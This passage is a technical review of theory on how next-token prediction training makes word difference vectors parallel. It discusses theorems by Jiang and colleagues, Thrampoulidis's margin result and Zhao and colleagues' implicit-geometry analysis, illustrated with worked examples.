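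For most current language models, $h_1 \neq h_0$ is still enough, because RMS normalization keeps the context vectors on a sphere or stretched sphere around the origin, where two different points never lie in the same direction. The counterexample shows a mistake in the statement of the theorem, but it requires context vectors whose lengths can vary freely.

### How well the loss represents training

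The loss in Theorem 4 leaves out more than the other contexts. It also drops the denominator of the softmax, and with it the influence that tokens have on one another. The effect is visible with only four tokens. Suppose "woman" follows "She is a" 99% of the time and "queen" 1%, while "man" and "king" never do. All four start with the same logit, and hence a probability of 1/4. Under the softmax loss, this context moves the difference vector of a pair by

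$$\eta\,\bigl[(p(a) - q(a)) - (p(b) - q(b))\bigr]\, h_1 ,$$

apart from the context's share of the data, where $a$ is the female token and $b$ the male one. For "woman" and "man" the bracket is $(0.99 - 0.25) - (0 - 0.25) = 0.99$, and for "queen" and "king" it is 0.01. With the loss in Theorem 4, the weight is $q(b)/q(a)$, which is 1 for both pairs. The softmax loss thus moves the rarer pair 99 times more slowly at first, a difference that the simplified loss removes.

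The rarer pair's difference vector converges to the same direction but remains shorter. Once the model has learned the right split between "woman" and "queen", and gives "man" and "king" the same tiny probability, the logarithm of $q(\text{queen})/q(\text{king})$ is lower than that of $q(\text{woman})/q(\text{man})$ by $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$. This gap is finite and both logarithms grow without bound, so it does not affect the limit. It may still be substantial at practical training times, since the growing coordinates in the worked example had reached only 13.8 by a time of one million.

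Soudry and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for the full softmax, but it assumes that each example has a single correct class. A context such as "She is a" has many followers. A proof for the softmax loss on text must handle several followers per context and many contexts at once.

Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that their simplified loss still captures what matters for the geometry. One is that the softmax is shift-invariant, so a loss can be written in terms of difference vectors without leaving anything out. This justifies working with differences in general, but the simplified loss includes only the differences within gender pairs. With three concepts there are eight tokens, and seven independent differences between their output vectors. Four of these are within gender pairs. The other three, such as the difference between "king" and "man", also affect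 the softmax probabilities after "She is a".

Their other reason concerns zero target probabilities. The closer the ratio of two probabilities is to zero, the larger the difference between their logits must be, so the zeros should dominate the direction of the difference vectors. This is true in the limit, because a component that grows without bound eventually exceeds any that stays finite by an arbitrarily large factor. But because logits are logarithms, the dominance develops slowly. To favour one token over another by 9 to 1, a difference vector needs an inner product of 2.2 with the context vector. It needs 6.9 for odds of 1,000 to 1, and 13.8 for a million to 1. The inner products for these near-zero probabilities are about three to six times as large as the one for 9 to 1, so ordinary odds still visibly affect the direction.

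Later work sometimes credits the result with more than it proves. A survey by Lee and colleagues cites the paper as a theoretical analysis showing that softmax and cross-entropy promote linear structure. That is the paper's aim, but the loss in Theorem 4 contains neither the softmax denominator nor the cross-entropy. Jiang and colleagues are more careful about the gradient-descent results. They call the loss a subproblem of next-token prediction and claim only that it points to a bias in the full training process. They also analyse full-batch gradient descent, although their experiments use random batches, and argue that the noise from the batches is negligible when the learning rate is small enough.

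## Proof for many contexts: what zero probabilities do

Thrampoulidis proved a result of this kind for the full softmax loss, with any number of contexts and several followers per context. The result still assumes that the context vectors stay fixed while the output vectors train. The proof treats positive and zero target probabilities separately.

Suppose "man" follows a context with probability 0.8 and "king" with probability 0.2. The predictions match these targets when

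$$(w_{\text{man}} - w_{\text{king}})\cdot h = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39 ,$$

which finite output vectors can satisfy exactly. If "queen" never follows the context, the ratio $q(\text{queen})/q(\text{man})$ should be zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Positive targets therefore fix finite differences between logits, while zeros make other differences grow for as long as training lasts.

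### Compatibility and separability

The loss can approach its floor, the entropy of the data, only if one set of output vectors can serve all contexts at once. Thrampoulidis splits this requirement into two conditions. The data are compatible if some output vectors satisfy

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot h_j = \log\frac{p_j(a)}{p_j(b)} \qquad \text{for all } a, b \in S_j$$

in every context $j$, where $S_j$ is the support. A context with $s$ followers contributes $s-1$ independent equations, and one with a single follower contributes none.

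The data are separable if some output vectors satisfy, again in every context,

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot h_j = 0 \quad (a, b \in S_j), \qquad (w_a - w_v)\cdot h_j \ge 1 \quad (a \in S_j,\; v \notin S_j) .$$

These vectors give all tokens in the support the same logit and every other token a logit at least 1 lower. (The 1 is a convention, since scaling the vectors up turns any positive gap into a gap of 1.)

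Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the output vectors. If $W_p$ meets the first condition and $W_d$ meets the second, then $W_p + \gamma W_d$ gives the right probability ratios within every support for any $\gamma$, because $W_d$ adds the same amount to every logit within a given support. The probability of each excluded token, relative to the probabilities of the tokens in the support, shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\gamma}$. The loss therefore approaches the entropy as $\gamma$ grows.

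Either condition can fail. Suppose $h_3 = h_1 + h_2$ and all three contexts allow "doctor" and "lawyer". Then the model's log-odds of "doctor" against "lawyer" in the third context must be the sum of its log-odds in the first two. If the model makes "doctor" twice as likely as "lawyer" in each of the first two contexts, it has to make it four times as likely in the third. If the ratios in the data don't fit this constraint, the lowest achievable loss is above the entropy and the theorem does not apply.

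### What gradient descent selects

Many matrices can play the part of $W_d$, and the loss would approach the same floor along any of them. Gradient descent selects the solution of a margin problem,

$$W^{\text{mm}} = \arg\min_W \lVert W\rVert \quad\text{such that } W \text{ meets the separability condition},$$

where the length $\lVert W\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Equivalently, it is the direction that separates allowed from excluded tokens by the widest gap for a given matrix length, while treating all allowed tokens alike.

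Each compatibility equation fixes the inner product of $W$ with a matrix that has $h_j$ in the row of $a$, $-h_j$ in the row of $b$ and zeros elsewhere. The linear combinations of these matrices form a subspace $\mathcal F$. If the data are compatible, the equations have exactly one solution in $\mathcal F$, which we call $W^\star$ and use to describe the finite part. The margin solution $W^{\text{mm}}$ is perpendicular to $\mathcal F$.

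Thrampoulidis proves that if the data are compatible and separable, and the step size is small enough, the output matrix $W_k$ after $k$ steps satisfies

$$\frac{W_k}{\lVert W_k\rVert} \to \frac{W^{\text{mm}}}{\lVert W^{\text{mm}}\rVert} , \qquad P_{\mathcal F}(W_k) \to W^\star ,$$

where $P_{\mathcal F}$ is the projection onto $\mathcal F$. The output vectors thus have a finite part, $W^\star$, which matches the log-odds, and a diverging part along $W^{\text{mm}}$. For given context vectors, the diverging part depends only on the supports. Changing "man" from 0.8 to 0.6 affects $W^\star$ and leaves $W^{\text{mm}}$ as it was. How often each context occurs affects neither limit.

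The loss is convex in $W$, so gradient descent brings it down to the entropy. Every finite matrix has a higher loss, so $W_k$ must grow without bound. To isolate the finite part, the proof uses a second loss whose softmax denominators include only the tokens in each context's support. This loss never exceeds the real one, and within $\mathcal F$ it reaches the entropy only at $W^\star$, so the projection of $W_k$ onto $\mathcal F$ must converge to $W^\star$.

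To show that the direction of $W_k$ converges to that of $W^{\text{mm}}$, the proof compares $W_k$ with a second matrix. This matrix has the same component in $\mathcal F$, but its perpendicular component points along $W^{\text{mm}}$ and is slightly longer than that of $W_k$. A perpendicular component of equal length in any other direction leaves a smaller gap for some excluded token, so that token's probability decays at a slower exponential rate. Once the matrices are large, the second matrix therefore has a loss no higher than that of $W_k$. By convexity, the next gradient step then makes nearly as much progress along $W^{\text{mm}}$ as along the current perpendicular direction. Summing over the steps shows that the cosine between $W_k$ and $W^{\text{mm}}$ approaches 1.

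This theorem gives no convergence rate for the direction, whereas in the earlier result for a single difference vector the direction error shrinks as $1/\log t$. It also allows the remainders to grow, as long as they grow more slowly than the diverging part.

The diverging part matters for concepts because two tokens that follow exactly the same contexts get the same diverging vector. If their vectors differed, swapping the two rows would produce a different matrix of the same length that also met every constraint, but the margin problem has only one solution. Thrampoulidis illustrates this with five words and three contexts in a plane. Words 1 and 5 follow the same two contexts, so they have the same diverging vector, but their finite parts differ because their probabilities differ. Word 3 follows only one context, and its diverging vector points in almost the same direction as that context's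 vector.

### Four tokens and two contexts

Let the context "he" have the vector $(1,0)$ and allow "man" with probability 0.8 and "king" with probability 0.2. Let "she" have the vector $(0,1)$ and allow "woman" with probability 0.3 and "queen" with probability 0.7. The compatibility equations fix two numbers, $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$ and $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$, and the finite part splits each evenly between two tokens.

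| Token | Finite part | Diverging part |
|---|---|---|
| man | (0.693, 0) | (1/2, −1/2) |
| king | (−0.693, 0) | (1/2, −1/2) |
| woman | (0, −0.424) | (−1/2, 1/2) |
| queen | (0, 0.424) | (−1/2, 1/2) |

In the diverging part, the logits of "man" and "king" are exactly 1 higher than those of the other two tokens after "he" and exactly 1 lower after "she". Setting the higher logits to 1/2 and the lower ones to −1/2 in each context achieves this with the least length.

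Now take the finite part plus $R$ times the diverging part, with the same $R$ for both contexts. The gender differences are

$$w_{\text{woman}} - w_{\text{man}} = (-R - 0.693,\; R - 0.424), \qquad w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}} = (-R + 0.693,\; R + 0.424) .$$

| Scale $R$ | Total probability of impossible tokens after "he" | After "she" | Cosine of the gender differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
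| 5 | 0.0054 | 0.0061 | 0.975 |
| 10 | 0.000036 | 0.000042 | 0.994 |

The finite parts separate the two differences by a fixed amount, which matters less as the diverging part they share grows. If the output vectors start at zero, the two contexts are equally common, and training follows gradient flow, $R$ reaches 10 at a time of roughly 55,000. A cosine of 0.999 requires an $R$ of about 25, which takes more than three million times as long to reach.

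Gradient descent does not keep the two scales exactly equal. A context's scale grows roughly like the logarithm of the product of its frequency and the training time. Here the scale for "she" ends up about 0.14 larger than the scale for "he", and if "she" were a hundred times rarer, its scale would be about 4.5 smaller. Such gaps stay constant while both scales grow, so they do not change the limit. At any realistic training time, though, the zeros of common contexts have more weight than those of rare ones.

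The royalty differences, by contrast, do not depend on $R$. "King" minus "man" is $(-1.386, 0)$ and "queen" minus "woman" is $(0, 0.847)$, so they stay perpendicular. Each context either allows both "king" and "man" or excludes both, and likewise for "queen" and "woman". The two tokens in each pair therefore have the same diverging vector, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

The second coordinate of "king" minus "man" is zero because gradient descent closes the gap between their logits after "she". Both tokens are impossible there, so the data don't determine the ratio of their probabilities. If one token starts with the higher logit, it also has the higher probability, so gradient descent lowers its logit faster. In this example, a small gap between the two logits shrinks in proportion to $e^{-R/2}$, by a factor of about 150 as $R$ goes from 0 to 10. With perpendicular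 context vectors, gradient descent therefore drives the ratio between the probabilities of two impossible tokens towards 1.

### Which zeros make differences parallel

When the context vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the margin problem splits into a separate problem for each context, and its solution can be read off a table of ones and zeros. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) calls this table the support matrix. Its entry $S_{yj}$ is 1 if token $y$ ever follows context $j$ and 0 otherwise. The diverging part of a difference vector is then

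$$w^{\text{mm}}_a - w^{\text{mm}}_b = \sum_j (S_{aj} - S_{bj})\, h_j .$$

Two difference vectors align in the limit if the corresponding differences between rows of the support matrix are parallel. Adding a context that allows only royal tokens and one that allows only common tokens gives this support matrix:

| Token | "he" | "she" | royal | common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
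| king | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| woman | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| queen | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both gender differences are now $(-1, 1, 0, 0)$, and both royalty differences are $(0, 0, 1, -1)$. Each concept has a single direction, and the two directions are perpendicular.

But contexts that allow only one next token can undo the alignment. If we add four such contexts, one for each token, with vectors perpendicular to all the others, the gender differences become $(-1,1,0,0,-1,0,1,0)$ and $(-1,1,0,0,0,-1,0,1)$, with a cosine of 0.5. With those four contexts alone, the cosine would be 0. The theorem applies in all of these cases, so it does not by itself imply that difference vectors become parallel.

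Whether the gender differences stay parallel depends on how the context vectors are arranged. Suppose the vector for the context that allows only "queen" is the sum of the vectors for "she" and for the royal context, and the other three new contexts follow the same pattern. Then the four-context solution already puts the allowed token ahead of every other token by at least 1 in each new context, so the margin solution does not change and the gender differences stay exactly parallel. Since most long contexts in a corpus are unique, alignment in a real model probably depends on its network building context vectors in a similar way.

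In a related example with three concepts, Jiang and colleagues show that the arrangement of the output vectors depends on which conditional probabilities the model learns. When it learns only those that depend on the first concept, the output vectors cluster by that concept's value. When it learns a limited set of those involving the first two concepts, the difference vectors for the second are parallel only among tokens that share a value of the first. Separating the concepts took a larger set of contexts.

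### How many contexts fit

Both conditions are certain to hold if the dimension $d$ exceeds the number $m$ of distinct contexts and the context vectors are linearly independent. Output vectors can then produce any desired logits in every context, because no context vector is a combination of the others. (Independence alone is enough for this, so $d = m$ also works, as in the example with "he" and "she".)

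Language models are far from this regime. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there may be about twenty times as many one-token contexts as dimensions in a 2,560-dimensional model, and longer contexts add many more. In Thrampoulidis's extension to whole sequences, contexts of every length count towards $m$. Among training sequences of equal length, the number of distinct contexts can only stay the same or rise as the contexts get longer, because every distinct short context is the beginning of at least one longer one. An appendix wrongly states that the number falls.

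The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The five-word illustration has three contexts in two dimensions and still meets both conditions. Its three context vectors are linearly dependent, but no two words follow all three contexts, so the equations never conflict. The arrangement above with sums of context vectors fits eight contexts into four dimensions. Thrampoulidis cites a 1965 result by Cover that puts the threshold at about two examples per dimension for ordinary two-class problems with points in general position. The corresponding threshold for next-token prediction was still unknown.

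The paper's footnotes and closing remarks suggest nonlinear networks as a possible solution, because they can gain parameters without a larger $d$. The output vectors and the network's parameters must still satisfy the two conditions together. However, the proof about gradient descent no longer applies, because it relies on a loss that is convex in the trained parameters.

Thrampoulidis tested the theorem in a small experiment where it should hold, using 50 contexts with random 60-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of 10 tokens, 6 of which could follow each context. Over 10,000 steps of gradient descent, the loss approached the entropy, about 1.445. The output matrix grew and turned towards $W^{\text{mm}}$, and its component in $\mathcal F$ converged to $W^\star$.

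### Replacing the zeros

If every token has a positive target in every context, nothing has to diverge. In the four-token example, give each impossible token a probability of 0.01 and multiply the other targets by 0.98. After "he", the targets are then 0.784 for "man", 0.196 for "king" and 0.01 for each of the other two. All log-odds are finite, and the gender differences converge to

$$w_{\text{woman}} - w_{\text{man}} = (-4.36,\; 3.38), \qquad w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}} = (-2.98,\; 4.23) .$$

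Their cosine stops near 0.956, however long training continues. The effect is the same as halting the original run when $R$ is about 3.7. If each impossible token had probability 0.001, the cosine would stop near 0.983, and with probability 0.1 it would stop near 0.65. The royalty differences remain perpendicular in all three cases.

Label smoothing makes nearly the same change. It takes a share $\alpha$ of every target distribution and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. With four tokens and $\alpha = 0.04$, each impossible token again receives 0.01, and the cosine stops at 0.958. Thrampoulidis mentions label smoothing as one source of targets spread over several tokens but does not analyse its effect. Under the theorem's definitions, every support then contains the whole vocabulary, so the separability condition has no excluded tokens and $W^{\text{mm}}$ is zero.

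Because the solution is finite, whatever part of the random start is perpendicular to the context vectors also never becomes negligible.

In a large vocabulary, though, ordinary label smoothing would barely limit the alignment. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each impossible token receives a probability of two millionths. The gender cosine for the same four tokens could then still reach about 0.996. Training might well stop before smoothing made any difference.

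The same reasoning applies to zeros that occur by chance in the sample. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* distinguishes tokens that cannot follow a context from tokens that just never follow it in the training data. A single "king" in a million occurrences of "She is a" would change the support, and therefore the limit in the theorem. But it would hardly affect training until the predicted probability of "king" had fallen to about one in a million, because until then the gradient $q(y) - p(y)$ is nearly what it would be with a target of zero.

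A bound by Jiang and colleagues shows what approximate zeros already require. Suppose every predicted probability lies within $\varepsilon$ of its target. Let $h_1$ and $h_0$ be the vectors of two contexts that differ only in fixing gender as female or male, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the targets of the female token after the first and the male token after the second. If both exceed $\varepsilon$, the pair's difference vector $\Delta$ satisfies

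$$\Delta\cdot(h_1 - h_0) > \ln\frac{(p_1-\varepsilon)(p_0-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

The printed version swaps the two context vectors by mistake. With targets of 0.5 and an error of 0.01, the inner product must exceed 7.8. The bound holds for any training method, but it does not fully determine the direction of $\Delta$.

### The explanation from matching log-odds

An older line of explanation for parallel word vectors uses ratios of positive probabilities and does not involve gradient descent. The equal-odds condition of Jiang and colleagues belongs to this line. Their Theorem 3 assumes

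$$\Delta\cdot h = \log\frac{p(\text{female})}{p(\text{male})} .$$

for every gender pair in every context that leaves gender open. All difference vectors then have the same inner products with these context vectors, which is why they agree within the space that the context vectors span.

Theorem 3 applies only to the projections of the difference vectors onto this space, because the target odds are infinite in contexts that determine gender. It therefore does not specify the component of $\Delta$ along those contexts, where the diverging part grows.

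Jiang and colleagues argue that statistically independent concepts meet the condition, but independence equalizes the odds in the data only in contexts where both tokens of a pair can occur. The condition also applies to "man" and "woman" after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", where both target probabilities are zero and the data don't determine the ratio.

The four-token example shows that the gap matters when royalty takes the role of gender. "He" and "she" each allow a royal and a non-royal token, and the concepts are independent if the royal token has probability 0.2 in both contexts. Gradient descent then matches every positive probability, yet "king" minus "man" approaches $(-1.386, 0)$ and "queen" minus "woman" approaches $(0, -1.386)$. These differences are perpendicular in the same space where Theorem 3 would make them identical. Adding a context that allows all four tokens, with a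 vector perpendicular to the other two, raises their cosine only to 0.5.

Theorem 10 extends the argument to dependent concepts. A graph represents the dependence by linking each concept to its neighbours. Once the neighbours' values are known, the concept is independent of all the others. The theorem applies to contexts that leave gender open but fix all of its neighbours, and the assumed log-odds are those of gender given the neighbours' values. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the projected difference vectors lie in a subspace of at most $2^n$ dimensions, where $n$ is the number of neighbours. This is a single line with no neighbours and up to eight dimensions with three.

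As stated, however, the assumption implies much more than that. The log-odds it prescribes depend only on the context, so they are the same for every pair, including pairs that the context excludes. All projected difference vectors therefore have the same inner product with any given context vector and must be identical, however many neighbours there are. The bound is correct but doesn't show how strong the assumption is. Restricting the assumption to pairs that can follow each context would make it more realistic, but the proof would no longer work.

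Thrampoulidis's theorem gives the log-odds argument a narrower place. What training does to a difference vector such as "woman" minus "man" depends on which of the two tokens a context allows:

| Context allows | What the data fix | Inner product of the difference vector with the context vector |
|---|---|---|
| both | a finite ratio | converges to the log-odds |
| only one | a ratio of zero or infinity | grows without bound |
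| neither | nothing | approaches 0 if the context vectors are perpendicular |

Matching log-odds explain the first row, and can make the finite parts parallel if enough contexts allow the tokens of several pairs at once. The second row does not require the pairs to have equal odds in any context. The gender differences still align when "woman" is rarer than "queen" after "she", as in the example.

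## Theory when context vectors are trained too

The proofs for fixed context vectors need a convex loss. When the context vectors are trained too, the logits are products of two trained quantities, and the loss is no longer convex. Jiang and colleagues therefore start from the smallest case, two vectors, each updated using the other, and then extend the analysis to one concept.

### Two vectors

Let $u$ stand for a difference vector and $v$ for a context vector, both trainable, with the loss $L = e^{-u\cdot v}$. The downhill direction for each vector is the other vector, so one step is

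$$u \leftarrow u + \eta L\, v, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \eta L\, u .$$

Adding and subtracting the two updates gives

$$u+v \;\leftarrow\; (1+\eta L)(u+v), \qquad u-v \;\leftarrow\; (1-\eta L)(u-v) .$$

If $\eta$ is below one divided by the initial loss, every step lengthens the sum $u+v$ and shortens the difference $u-v$ without changing the direction of either. The inner product $u\cdot v$ equals $(\lVert u+v\rVert^2 - \lVert u-v\rVert^2)/4$, so it rises and the loss falls. The loss cannot level off above zero, because the sum would then grow by at least a fixed factor per step and drive the loss to zero. So the sum grows without bound while the difference stays bounded, and the cosine between $u$ and $v$ tends to 1, which is Theorem 12 of Jiang and colleagues. The exception is a start at $u = -v$, where the sum stays at zero, both vectors shrink to zero and the loss tends to 1.

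For example, take $u = (1,0)$, $v = (0,1)$ and $\eta = \tfrac12$. After one step the vectors are $(1, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12, 1)$, with a cosine of 0.8, and after two steps the cosine is 0.9. If the steps are infinitely small, the lengths of the sum and the difference have a constant product. Two perpendicular vectors that both start with length $r$ then satisfy

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{q}{\sqrt{q^2 + r^4}}, \qquad q = u\cdot v = -\ln L .$$

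With $r = 1$, the cosine is 0.981 when the loss has fallen to 0.0067. With $r = 0.1$, it exceeds 0.9999 when the loss has fallen only from 1 to 0.37. Small starting vectors help here, as they did with fixed context vectors.

Late in training, however, the angle still closes like $1/\log t$, no faster than with fixed context vectors. The part of the initialization that keeps the vectors apart now shrinks, but the two vectors share the growth, so each lengthens only like $\sqrt{\log t}$.

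### One concept and many pairs

Theorem 5 returns to "She is a" and "He is a", with context vectors $h_1$ and $h_0$, and to $K$ pairs of tokens that differ only in gender, with difference vectors $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_K$. The loss is the simplified one from Theorem 4, but now all of these vectors train. Jiang and colleagues assume that they start mutually perpendicular and equally long. (The version they prove in an appendix lets the context vectors have one common length and the difference vectors another.)

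At the start, every exponential in the loss equals 1. The starting position treats all pairs alike, and both contexts alike apart from the sign, so the exponentials keep a common value $\ell$ throughout training. With $D = h_1 - h_0$ and $T = \sum_i \Delta_i$, the updates become

$$T \leftarrow T + K\eta\ell\, D, \qquad D \leftarrow D + 2\eta\ell\, T .$$

Multiplying $T$ by $\sqrt2$ and $D$ by $\sqrt K$ turns these into the updates for $u$ and $v$ above, so $T$ and $D$ align and grow without bound. Every $\Delta_i$ receives the same additions, so the differences between them stay at their starting values. The cosine between any two difference vectors therefore tends to 1, as does the cosine between each of them and $h_1 - h_0$. Theorem 4 could not guarantee the second limit. The perpendicular start also rules out the counterexample to Theorem 4, where one context vector was twice the other.

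The symmetry condition is demanding. For one concept out of ten, the theorem needs 512 difference vectors and two context vectors that are all perpendicular to one another, which requires at least 514 dimensions. Each additional concept doubles the number of difference vectors. Jiang and colleagues reply that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and that their simulations worked without the condition. This makes the conclusion plausible for other initializations but does not extend the proof, which requires all the exponentials to be exactly equal and does not estimate how a small inequality would develop over unlimited training.

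Under the simplified loss, $h_1 + h_0$ never changes while $h_1 - h_0$ grows, so the two context vectors end up pointing in opposite directions. In a real model, though, the other terms of the loss would presumably keep them close, because "She is a" and "He is a" must agree on almost everything except gender.

### Unrelated concepts

Jiang and colleagues also give conditions under which different concepts have perpendicular directions. Suppose the model's probabilities match the targets wherever those are positive. Let $h_{\text{open}}$ belong to a context that leaves both gender and royalty open, and $h_{\text{royal}}$ to one that fixes only royalty. According to their Theorem 7,

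$$(w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}})\cdot(h_{\text{royal}} - h_{\text{open}}) = 0 ,$$

provided that gender and royalty are unrelated, in the sense that the graph of dependences between concepts separates them.

The proviso is unnecessary. Learning that the next token is royal rules out "man" and "woman" and divides the probabilities of "queen" and "king" by the same number. The log-odds of "queen" against "king", and hence the inner products in the equation, therefore stay the same however strongly gender and royalty depend on each other. This is consistent with a remark by Jiang and colleagues that their simulated concepts were nearly perpendicular whatever the graph.

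To get from contexts to output vectors, Corollary 8 also assumes matched representations. This means that, for each concept, all difference vectors point along one direction, and switching the concept in a context moves the context vector along that same direction. By the equation above, the gender direction is perpendicular to $h_{\text{royal}} - h_{\text{open}}$. The same argument for "man" and "woman" shows that it is perpendicular to $h_{\text{common}} - h_{\text{open}}$. It is therefore perpendicular to the difference of these two vectors, $h_{\text{royal}} - h_{\text{common}}$, which by assumption lies along the royalty direction, so the gender and royalty directions are perpendicular.

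When concepts are dependent, the matching can still prevent the differences for one concept from pointing the same way. If "woman" is more common than "man" but "king" is more common than "queen", the two gender differences have inner products of opposite sign with $h_{\text{open}}$, so they cannot be positive multiples of one direction.

A model's predictions do not determine whether its output and context vectors represent a concept in the same direction, because the change of coordinates that preserves the predictions sends a shared direction $u$ to $Au$ for output vectors and to $A^{-\top}u$ for context vectors. Theorem 5 suggests that gradient descent can make the directions match, at least for one concept at a time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the match may be imperfect in real models.

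### Free context vectors

A more general approach keeps the full softmax loss and drops the assumptions about concepts. In Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, each of the $m$ distinct contexts has its own trainable vector, as if the network could place contexts anywhere. The output vectors form the rows of a matrix $W$, the context vectors form the columns of $H$, and $Z = WH$ holds all the logits. The objective is the cross-entropy plus a penalty on length,

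$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert W\rVert^2 + \lVert H\rVert^2\right) ,$$

and the theory asks where the best solution goes as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. It assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, although one fewer is enough.

The penalty has a simple form in terms of the logits. A singular value decomposition writes $Z$ as a sum of patterns,

$$Z = \sum_k \sigma_k\, a_k b_k^\top ,$$

where $a_k$ gives every token a score, $b_k$ gives every context a score, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pattern. The score lists have length 1, and different patterns have perpendicular lists. The cheapest way to build a pattern is to split its strength evenly, with $\sqrt{\sigma_k}\,a_k$ on the token side and $\sqrt{\sigma_k}\,b_k$ on the context side, at a cost of $\lambda\sigma_k$. The whole penalty is then $\lambda$ times the sum of the singular values, which is called the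 nuclear norm. Penalizing it favours logits made of few patterns, or in other words of low rank.

Zhao and colleagues prove that as $\lambda$ goes to zero, the logits behave like

$$Z \approx Z^{\text{fin}} + R\, Z^{\text{mm}}, \qquad R \to \infty .$$

The finite part $Z^{\text{fin}}$ is sparse, with nonzero entries only where a token can follow a context, and it sets the log-odds among the allowed tokens. The diverging part $Z^{\text{mm}}$ depends only on the support matrix. It has the smallest nuclear norm among logit matrices that meet the constraints of Thrampoulidis's margin problem, which require the allowed tokens in each context to have equal logits and all other tokens to have logits at least 1 lower. Free context vectors can always satisfy these constraints, so compatibility and separability no longer need checking.

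Contexts with the same support can therefore end up with the same direction, which Zhao and colleagues call subspace collapse. A context that allows "man" with probability 0.8 and "king" with 0.2 would share its limiting direction with one with these probabilities reversed. The model can still predict different probabilities for the two contexts, because the finite part encodes the odds. Tokens that follow exactly the same contexts can again share a diverging output vector.

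All these results describe the best solution as the penalty shrinks to zero, and gradient descent without a penalty need not follow the same path. Other researchers had proved that the two match for some convex problems. This problem is not convex in $W$ and $H$, so Zhao and colleagues call the connection heuristic and list it among their open questions.

Zhao's 2025 University of British Columbia thesis, *The implicit geometry of language*, makes a stronger claim. According to its abstract, it proves that gradient descent drives directional convergence in this model when trained with the cross-entropy and a ridge penalty (the penalty on length above). With a fixed positive penalty, however, the best vectors are finite, and contexts with equal supports but different odds generally keep different directions. The collapse described in the abstract occurs in the limit as the penalty goes to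 zero, which is the case the 2024 theorem covers. That theorem does not show that gradient descent produces the collapse, so the stronger claim rests on the thesis alone.

### From allowed contexts to parallel differences

Computing $Z^{\text{mm}}$ is expensive for a large vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues propose a stand-in, the centred support matrix $\tilde S$, which is the support matrix minus the mean of each column:

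$$\tilde S_{yj} = S_{yj} - \frac{|S_j|}{V} .$$

Here $|S_j|$ is the number of tokens in the support of context $j$, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. This matrix always meets the constraints because each column has only two values, which differ by exactly 1. Whether it has the smallest nuclear norm depends on the data. A sufficient condition is that setting all its singular values to 1 gives a matrix with negative entries wherever a token is excluded.

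When $\tilde S$ is the solution, the $k$-th coordinate of a token's diverging vector is $\sqrt{\sigma_k}\,a_k(y)$, up to a rotation shared by all tokens. Since $\sigma_k a_k(y) = \sum_j \tilde S_{yj}\, b_k(j)$, this equals

$$w^{\text{mm}}_{y,k} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma_k}} \sum_j \tilde S_{yj}\, b_k(j) .$$

The output vector is thus a linear function of the token's row in the table. Subtracting two rows cancels the column means, which leaves

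$$w^{\text{mm}}_{\text{woman},k} - w^{\text{mm}}_{\text{man},k} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma_k}} \sum_j \bigl(S_{\text{woman},j} - S_{\text{man},j}\bigr)\, b_k(j) .$$

If replacing "man" with "woman" adds and removes exactly the same allowed contexts as replacing "king" with "queen", then the right-hand side is the same for both pairs. The two difference vectors are then equal in both length and direction, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen". Conversely, if the difference vectors are equal, the two replacements must add and remove the same contexts, because the linear function loses no information about the rows. Even a single context about beehives that allows "queen" but neither "king" nor "woman" therefore makes the difference vectors unequal.

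The four contexts "he", "she", royal and common from the earlier example pass the test. Their table has two patterns, one for gender and one for royalty, each with strength $\sqrt2$. The four output vectors form a square, with gender along one side and royalty along the adjacent side.

Contexts that allow only one token complicate this. Add some for each of the four tokens, equally many each. The symmetry of the example then reduces the margin problem to one unknown, and at most one further pattern appears, which sets "man" and "queen" against "king" and "woman". If $\sigma_g$ is the strength of the gender pattern and $\sigma_3$ that of the third pattern, the cosine of the gender differences is

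$$\cos = \frac{\sigma_g - \sigma_3}{\sigma_g + \sigma_3} .$$

The result depends on how many distinct contexts of each shared kind ("he", "she", royal, common) there are for every one-token context of each token:

| Shared contexts per one-token context | Cosine from the margin problem | Cosine from $\tilde S$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
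| 6 | 1 | 0.57 |

From a ratio of 6 upwards, the nuclear norm removes the third pattern altogether. The context that allows only "queen" then gets the sum of the vectors for "she" and for royalty, which is the arrangement that keeps gender differences parallel when context vectors are fixed. A preference for low rank can therefore produce that arrangement without anyone building it in. The stand-in $\tilde S$ misses this, since it keeps the third pattern at any ratio. (For speed, Zhao and colleagues also use a cruder version that skips a matrix square root. It would give 0.5 instead of 0.27 in the third row.)

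In this example, differences are parallel only when shared contexts outnumber one-token contexts. Most long contexts in a corpus occur only once, so real text falls at the other end of the table, where one-token contexts outnumber shared ones.

### One continuation per context

In the top row of the table, every context has a single continuation and each token continues equally many contexts. In this case, $\tilde S$ solves the margin problem exactly. All output vectors have the same length, and the cosine between any two of them is $-1/(V-1)$, so "queen" is no closer to "king" than to "and". This outcome is called neural collapse, and researchers know it well from image classifiers.

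For four different tokens, the inner product of two difference vectors is

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot(w_c - w_d) = w_a\cdot w_c - w_a\cdot w_d - w_b\cdot w_c + w_b\cdot w_d .$$

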